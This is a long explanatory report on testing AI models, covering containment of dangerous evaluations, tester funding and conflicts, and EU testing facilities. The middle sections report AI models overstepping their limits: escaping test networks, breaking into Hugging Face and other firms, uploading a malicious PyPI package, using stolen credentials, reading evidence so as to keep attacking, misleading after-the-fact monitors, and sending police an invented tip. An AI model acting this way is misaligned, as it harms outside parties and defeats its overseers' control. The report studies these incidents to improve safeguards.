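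AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have now solved. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that, despite its name, Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, so the result is only indirect evidence about industrial plants. A model that can get through a well-secured office network would probably not get stuck where Mythos Preview did in April, but it might still fail at the industrial equipment beyond that network.

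Realistic cyber tests also need reliable walls, since agents in another AISI evaluation acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

### A robot dog and an office shop

Some of the most realistic tests have been private and small. In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. One team of four could use Claude and the other could not. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. With only one team on each side, a single good programmer could account for much of the difference. Individuals vary so much that even the 153 people in the laboratory trial were too few.

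In spring 2025, Anthropic also worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Anthropic staff talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

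Avoiding these failures did not require unusual knowledge of retail. A written test on pricing would probably have shown that the model could identify selling below cost as a mistake, but it took a month of dealing with friendly, persistent customers to show that the model would still make it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the business became mostly profitable. Newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but they also had better software for tracking customers and stock, and a second AI agent as a manager. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to the models alone. To separate the causes, Anthropic could have given the old model the new tools for a few weeks, much as METR reruns old models when it changes its tasks.

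The customers also mattered. Around the same time, Andon Labs installed a similar AI-run shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters deliberately manipulated it into giving away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars. A company that wants an agent to handle its sales would learn more from a month with customers trying to manipulate it than from another profitable quarter with cooperative colleagues.

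## How is a test kept from harming the world outside it?

The newsroom shop's losses fell on people who had agreed to the experiment, but other tests can hurt people who haven't agreed to anything. A test car can hit a pedestrian, and a rocket can come down on a town. Physical test sites have procedures to prevent such accidents, and those for rockets are among the strictest. AI developers had much weaker procedures in 2026, when several found that their models had broken into strangers' computers during tests.

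### How a rocket range contains a launch

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the FAA to launch a commercial rocket. The FAA's 2020 licensing rules, called Part 450, start with a hazard analysis. The company works out how the rocket could fail, where the debris would land and how many people it would injure or kill. The expected number of casualties among the public may be at most one per 10,000 launches.

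The company then keeps people, ships and aircraft out of the areas where debris is most likely to fall. During the flight, a safety officer or an onboard computer compares the rocket's path with limits called abort criteria, and destroys the rocket or shuts down its engines if it crosses one. Engineers set these limits before the launch so that nobody has to debate them while a rocket is heading toward a populated area.

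The stop system has to work even if the rest of the rocket fails. Where a failure could hurt many people, Part 450 requires the system to be 99.9% reliable, at 95% confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this directly would take about 3,000 activations without a failure, so engineers rely heavily on duplicate parts and component tests.

After an accident, the company must notify the FAA within 24 hours, or immediately if someone has died or been seriously injured. It must also send a preliminary report within five days. The FAA can refuse the next launch. At government ranges such as Cape Canaveral, the range's commanders can also stop a countdown.

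SpaceX's first full Starship flight, in April 2023, showed why a range needs several of these measures. The rocket lost control and took about 40 seconds to break up after the stop system fired. Nobody was hurt, largely because the rocket was over the sea and SpaceX had cleared the area. The company had to improve the stop system before flying again that November.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that it ran itself and had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for material that would help them solve the test exercises.

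OpenAI had warnings before the models reached the internet on 8 July. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that the models had taken over an internal software service. It made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. A written rule to stop whenever a model attacks the test infrastructure would probably have ended the run in June.

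OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General says in a lawsuit against the company, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, since it had disclosed it on 16 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither of the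 first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic ran the next test itself, asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented witness statement. The instructions had forbidden logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the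 tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

| Incident | Whose test environment? | Start | Detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular | January | August | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models | Irregular | April for the earliest | 23–24 July | Up to about three months |
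| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| False police tip | Anthropic, on the live web | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| OpenAI research model | OpenAI | 20 September | 20 September | Less than a day |

Detection was much faster in the September case, when OpenAI's monitors caught a model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch failed.

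### Bad walls or bad behaviour?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. Many security experts took a similar view of the 2026 incidents in general, arguing that basic controls could have prevented them.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had reconstructed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had recklessly pursued their task.

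Good evidence supports both explanations. A properly isolated network would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models were inclined to do. But in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, newer Claude models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The next configuration error could therefore have similar results.

### What the developers changed

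Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks a model's escape attempts before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These organisations should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also monitor each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

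Two of the practices are less obvious. Testers should check that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when they cannot finish a task, whereas a weeding robot that finds no weeds does not leave the test field to look for them. Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false. After the police incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

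OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) introduced stronger isolation and an abort rule. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environment it built and how it had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

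OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the path from training to release. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the work now pauses automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate stop system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the stop system goes down, which is a sensible design after the reported failure in September.

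### Where the comparison with a range breaks down

Developers now have some version of every practice on a rocket range, but none of them works in quite the same way.

| Rocket range | Model test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough | Engineers can calculate where debris will fall, but not everything a model may try |
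| Closed ground | Offline environment | One open connection leads to the whole internet |
| Safety officer | Staff and automated monitors | Many copies can act faster than people can read |
| Independent stop system | Control Room | Software that a model has already sent elsewhere keeps running |
| Abort criteria | Pause after 30 minutes of doubt | An attack may be part of the exercise |
| Accident report | Public disclosure | The developer sets most of the rules |
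| Authority that can refuse | Internal safety review | The developer reviews itself |

Testing a rocket far from people keeps them safe, but distance doesn't protect them from a model. Mythos 5's package was on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's own security system took the package down, which switching off the model would not have done.

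The problem is worse when many agents act quickly. The California complaint describes hundreds of agents acting together against Hugging Face. If 300 agents each act once every ten seconds, they take about 1,000 actions in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 to decide. In that hour, the same agents could take 108,000 actions. Faster detection therefore matters more than a faster stop button, and an automatic pause is much safer than waiting for staff to decide.

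A monitor can also lose its independence if it relies on the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Rocket ranges don't have this problem, because a rocket cannot influence the safety officer's decision. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour, but at least one barrier should not depend on the model's explanations, such as a rule that blocks all traffic out of the test network.

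Sealing off a test makes it less realistic. An agent that will work on the web behaves differently without web access, and Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model then took unauthorised actions. Evaluators could copy the necessary websites into an offline network, or use real sites whose owners have agreed to take part. But convincing copies can also mislead a model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model examined the real internet and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack once it realised the mistake, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. If models often meet realistic copies in tests, they may have more reason to treat a real hospital as a copy.

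Clear limits make a test safer but also easier for the model to detect. Evaluators could resolve this by measuring dangerous abilities offline with explicit limits, and studying ordinary conduct in a more natural setting with the safeguards on.

Of the safeguards at public testbeds, an authority that can refuse a test has the weakest counterpart in AI evaluation. A developer can withhold an unreleased model from an evaluator with poor containment, much as a range can turn away a rocket company, but usually nobody outside the developer has that power over its own tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues, but describes safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's promise to halt development at a critical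 level of risk until it has suitable safeguards is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier developers to have a safety policy. OpenAI now wants governments to impose security requirements, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Who is liable, and who must report?

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an early example of how blame can fall after a fatal road test. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with members of the victim's family.

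California's case against OpenAI may establish how courts treat AI tests that escape containment. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported the lawsuit on 16 November. The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and it seeks a court order and civil penalties. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled yet, and because OpenAI was testing its own models, a ruling may not settle how the law applies when a third party runs the test.

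If a developer's model breaks into a hospital's database while a non-profit evaluator is testing it, the hospital could accuse the evaluator of leaving a connection open and the developer of supplying a dangerous model without checking the test environment. A court might find both negligent and divide the damages between them. Their contract could determine which of them ultimately pays, but it could not cancel the hospital's claim. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a good way to organise repairs but not an admission of legal liability.

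Reporting duties have a similar gap. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, requires developers, but not outside testers, to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside that part of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows Californian and EU law, applies its risk assessments to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype.

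Companies have begun to set their own schedules for disclosing safety incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, so the public may wait longest to learn of incidents that harmed outsiders. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases.

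Launch law protects victims better by requiring a US launch company to carry insurance for claims by outsiders, up to the largest loss that the FAA considers probable or $500 million, whichever is lower. Few independent evaluators could pay for the damage from a serious break-in, so developers could require similar insurance, or provide it, before handing over a model without safeguards. Their contract should also let either side stop a run and require whichever side discovers a break-in to tell the victim within a day. Anthropic took three days to tell the victims after identifying its first three cases, but by then the earliest was about three months old.

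## Who pays for the test, and does it change the result?

Evaluators already depend on developers for model access and computing, and they would depend on them further if developers also insured them. Each form of dependence gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, and they may not notice its effect.

### How a tester can be captured

Payment by the tested firm is the most obvious way that funding could change a result. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

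A tester that takes no fee can still depend on the company it tests for access. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it assesses, and it cannot study their unreleased models without their consent. METR has still criticised these companies, though outsiders cannot know whether it softened any of its criticism.

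Staff can also move between testers and the companies they test. Richard Causey worked on Enron's audit at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen before Enron hired him, and he later became its chief accounting officer. Andersen kept approving accounts that hid Enron's debts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron, so the personal ties were only part of the problem. American law now makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. Similar moves happen in AI evaluation. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had earlier led a research team at OpenAI. Barring such people would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, so a waiting period and public disclosure seem more sensible.

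A public body may have a duty to promote the industry it checks. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and Congress gave licensing to a separate body. The TEFs have a milder version of this conflict, since they exist to help products reach the market.

Governments and donors can also pressure a tester. Microsoft and Amazon left the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that had planned a network of testing laboratories, after leaders of the US health department publicly attacked it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Donors may have interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn, who gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. There is no sign that the gift changed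 any of Epoch AI's results.

A conflict of interest can bias a test result, but somebody has to repeat the tester's measurements to find out whether it did. Economists did this on a large scale in India.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and water, and sent a report to the regulator. As safeguards, an auditor could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

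Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the economists took 473 factories in two regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

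- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

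Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the re-checks found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
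|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

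Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories account for much of this. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although the economists had good reason to think the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits the regulator's habits. It rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit but usually did so, or cut off its power, at more than ten times the limit, so honest reports changed behaviour where a heavy penalty was likely.

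The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but nobody had randomised its timing. The study lasted only two years, and auditors and re-checkers might have started to collude later. Still, the trial is much stronger evidence than a list of scandals, because the same firms gave different answers under different incentives.

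### Copying it with a handful of evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists six third-party evaluators of large-scale AI risks, though it acknowledges that the list is incomplete. There are more now, but only a few can test a frontier model for dangers such as biological risks.

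The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy based on their revenue or computing, and a separate body could use it to pay the evaluators. But the money in Gujarat came from the study's funds, so the trial does not show that factories would have accepted a levy.

Random assignment would work less well. If only three organisations are qualified, a developer can guess which ones might be assigned and stay on good terms with all of them. Assignment would still stop a developer from replacing an evaluator after a harsh report. Assignments should probably last two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn how a client works, as an evaluator of a frontier developer's systems clearly would.

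Re-checks would need to be more frequent, because an evaluator that does five evaluations a year, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, has about a one in three chance of getting through the year without any. A better rule would be to repeat part of every major evaluation. The Gujarat re-checkers came from colleges that never competed for these audits, and government institutes could similarly re-check the work of private evaluators.

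The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to transfer, because evaluators have no true reading to check their results against. Paying evaluators to agree with one another would encourage them to copy the most common view. A bonus could instead depend on how well they judge cases with known answers, such as the sandbagging models in AISI's auditing game, that are mixed in with the real work.

A market with few evaluators may still need safeguards. Duflo and colleagues take seriously the argument that it needs fewer because a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a false report, but they point to recent American history, in which a concentrated market did not keep reports reliable without oversight. For example, the handful of agencies that dominate credit rating gave top marks to many mortgage securities that later failed.

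### What evaluators live on

METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR does not accept money from companies, partly to keep its research accurate. Having many donors also makes it easier to survive the loss of one.

Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, has a less balanced set of donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of at least $70,000, and about 96% of the roughly $50 million with a stated amount came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also does paid work for governments and for developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It considers whether it will have full editorial independence before choosing a partner. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small financial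 interest in the industry's success.

Arena is a commercial company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, a university project in which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It now sells detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million eight months after it launched this service. Its venture capital includes $150 million that it announced in January under its earlier name, LMArena (2026). In *New Product*, LMArena promised to use the same method for every model, with no preferential treatment. That is the right promise, but some of the companies whose models it ranks now pay it, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them.

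The British and American institutes are publicly funded. Britain gave what became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 to set up its American counterpart.

| Body | Main income | Whom it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| TEFs | EU and national subsidies | Clients, who decide what to test |
| British and American institutes | Government budgets | Ministers or Congress, and developers for access |
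| METR | Donations | Donors, and developers for access and free computing |
| Epoch AI | Donations, plus paid work | One large donor, and clients that include developers |
| Arena | Sales of evaluations, and venture capital | Developers as customers, and investors |

### Health laboratories that nobody would pay for

CHAI's members include hospitals and technology companies. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test medical AI before hospitals bought it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to examine everything itself, and officials in the Biden administration supported the idea. Two senior health officials joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members and left in July 2024.

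Critics thought that large companies would control their smaller rivals' access to the market. Reader (2024) reported in March that start-ups and their investors were worried and had been left out of the planning. That May, Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* (Healthcare IT News) reports that Republican lawmakers also objected to laboratories that charge fees and suggested that there would be a significant conflict of interest. In October 2025, the health department's deputy secretary and the head of the FDA wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* (Washington Examiner) that they would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories or let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator.

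CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says the group never wanted to be a gatekeeper and met officials at their request. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had given up the laboratories around the start of 2025 because hospitals were more interested in monitoring the AI they already used. One wealthy hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. By his account, CHAI dropped the plan months before the attack in October, so the attack could not have been the reason.

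The worry about large companies was reasonable. CHAI reported in January 2026 slides that 75% of its members describe themselves as industry, and that only 24% of those are start-ups. But some critics had interests too, since investors in start-ups may profit if the start-ups' products reach hospitals with fewer checks. The planned network never opened, so there are no results to show whether it would have favoured anyone.

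The plan also lacked an obvious source of money. When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be and who would pay. Lawmakers objected to fees, and the health department later ruled out taxes. That left hospitals and donors to pay, and many small hospitals could not have afforded to. A levy on all medical AI companies, paid into a pool like Gujarat's, might have resolved the objection to fees, although someone independent would have had to run the pool.

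### Who owned the answers to FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had achieved an impressive score of about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying.

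Critics objected to the secrecy and to the access. A company with the answer key could train on it or use the scores to choose between versions of a model, while its competitors could not. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI said that a benchmark of this quality is expensive to make and that it had approached several funders before OpenAI. It admitted that it should have been more open with contributors and promised that in future it would disclose such terms from the start.

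No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. The harm was that readers could not properly judge the o3 score when it appeared. The holdout set only partly solves this. For a model scoring around 25%, results on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a small advantage would go unnoticed. OpenAI also had the text of the holdout problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

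Epoch AI's funding page now lists OpenAI's payments for the original benchmark, for a data audit in 2026 and for work on a newer set of unsolved problems. Unsolved problems have no answer key to leak, which removes the main objection to letting a developer help pay for them.

### Twenty-seven private entries

The third dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Arena grew out of. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused it of favouring a few large developers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

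Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private tests, in which developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta had 27 such entries in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and give two figures for it, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. They also entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

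Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

The difference between the copies was ordinary noise, but noise is why entering many versions raises the highest score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly as in the experiment. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. More votes per version reduce both the standard error and this gain. Arena is right that fresh votes correct this part of the advantage, so it matters most in the days after a release, when newspapers report the rankings.

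When the versions really differ, Arena regards picking the best one as useful feedback that helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that developers will instead find the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may be no better at anything else. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was customised to please human judges, and did not make this clear. Arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers.

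The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, had published a policy in March 2024 under which it tested unreleased models anonymously and gave the results privately to their developers. So the practice was not wholly secret, but Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. Arena said it had always treated developers equally and had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories, which may not have known they could ask.

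One disagreement was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and 29.7% for others with published weights, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena agreed to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes if the developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel. This rule would have covered Meta's 27 versions but not the 10 that Singh and colleagues counted for Google. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time. Publishing every score seems better, because readers could then see how many versions a developer tested to get its best score.

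Arena launched its paid service several months after the study, so income from that service cannot explain the disputed practices. Supplying popular new models may have been enough to give developers influence. The new income makes a clear policy more important.

### Does public money secure independence?

A publicly funded tester does not have to please the firms it tests to pay its staff. But public funding does not give it access to unreleased models, so a country that wants its institute to be independent also needs to give it a legal right to test.

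Public inspectors can also be overworked, badly managed or corrupt. In Gujarat, the court had introduced private audits because people thought the state's own inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. The economists' reforms there relied on assigning auditors and re-checking their work, as well as changing who paid them.

Governments also have their own aims. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it duties that include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI can still measure a model accurately, but that duty puts it in an awkward position when it tests a Chinese competitor's model, as it did with Kimi K3. Working with the British institute made the result more convincing, and a repeat of the test by a country without a leading developer of its own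 would make it more convincing still.

An institute that has to ask for money every year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the minister who decides its funding, or a national company that the minister admires. It may also favor projects that produce a quick announcement over a two-year study of whether its tests predict anything. A budget fixed for five years would reduce this pressure, though a new government could still change the institute's mission.

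An evaluator funded by fees, donations or taxes depends on whoever provides the money. A levy fixed in law for several years, with a separate body assigning the evaluators, would protect them from more of the resulting pressures than any of those three sources. Evaluators who do not rely on the same ministry for money should also re-check the government institutes' work.

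## What are public bodies now building to test general-purpose models?

Governments in Europe and the United States are setting up new bodies to test AI, but a body's name and size don't show how much it can do. New York's new centre has more than 80 scientists but apparently no right to see a model before its release. The EU's AI Office, which has a unit of only 36 people, can demand a model's weights.

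### A new EU testbed for European companies

The European Commission first planned a TEF for generative AI. Tikopro's *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, a notice for possible applicants, lists an indicative budget of €10 million and a requirement for a network of sites in at least three countries. The Commission has since widened the plan to cover AI applications in general, including generative ones, in sectors that the four existing TEFs don't cover. The indicative EU contribution is now €16 million. Member states can match it, which would give the facility about €32 million for two to three years.

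The call for bids should open in early 2027, and the Commission expects to sign contracts at the end of that year, so the first tests are unlikely before 2028. Nobody has chosen the consortium that will supply the staff. Like the existing TEFs, the facility will take products at readiness levels 6 to 8, so it will test general-purpose models only as parts of products. Clients will probably choose their own tests, as they do at those facilities. The results will not bind anyone, although regulators can send companies from their sandboxes to the facility.

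Only technology providers with headquarters in the EU or another eligible country may use it. The Commission justifies this rule by saying that the programme aims to support European companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore could not book a test, and letting them book through a European subsidiary would defeat the rule's purpose.

But the rule restricts the client and does not appear to restrict the model inside the client's product, although a parallel EU scheme for generative AI in public offices does require European models. A French company could bring a hospital chatbot that runs on an American model. The facility would have the same access to that model as any customer, after its release and with its safeguards on. If the chatbot invented drug doses, the French company could change the chatbot's instructions or switch to another model, but the facility could not make the American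 developer fix anything. A foreign model with published weights would be easier to examine, because the client could install it on the facility's own computers.

The facility could still learn something about foreign models if it recorded which one each product uses. If five medical products run on the same model and all confuse two similar drug names, the fault is probably in the model. The five clients could report it through the AI Office's channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

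### Checking products already on sale

The EU is also preparing Union testing facilities to serve market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products after they reach the market. The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) describes the first step, a €1.5 million project that the Commission has since awarded. The project team must develop ways to test whether AI systems comply with the AI Act, try them on some systems, and train the authorities' staff. It must also give independent technical advice on request and recommend how to set up a permanent facility.

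In such a facility, the manufacturer would not choose the test. Suppose a Polish authority suspects that a recruitment tool unfairly rejects older applicants. It could ask the facility to send the tool thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in age. The facility's report would not bind the manufacturer, but the authority could use it as evidence for an order to fix the tool.

The pilot's €1.5 million budget is enough to develop a method but not to build a large laboratory. If an expert costs €100,000 a year, the budget would pay for 15 years of one person's work, with nothing left for computing. But the team has more time than it expected. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028.

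If the Commission asks existing TEF sites to do this work too, some may have to inspect products they helped to improve. A site could avoid this by refusing to inspect former clients' products.

### What the AI Office can demand

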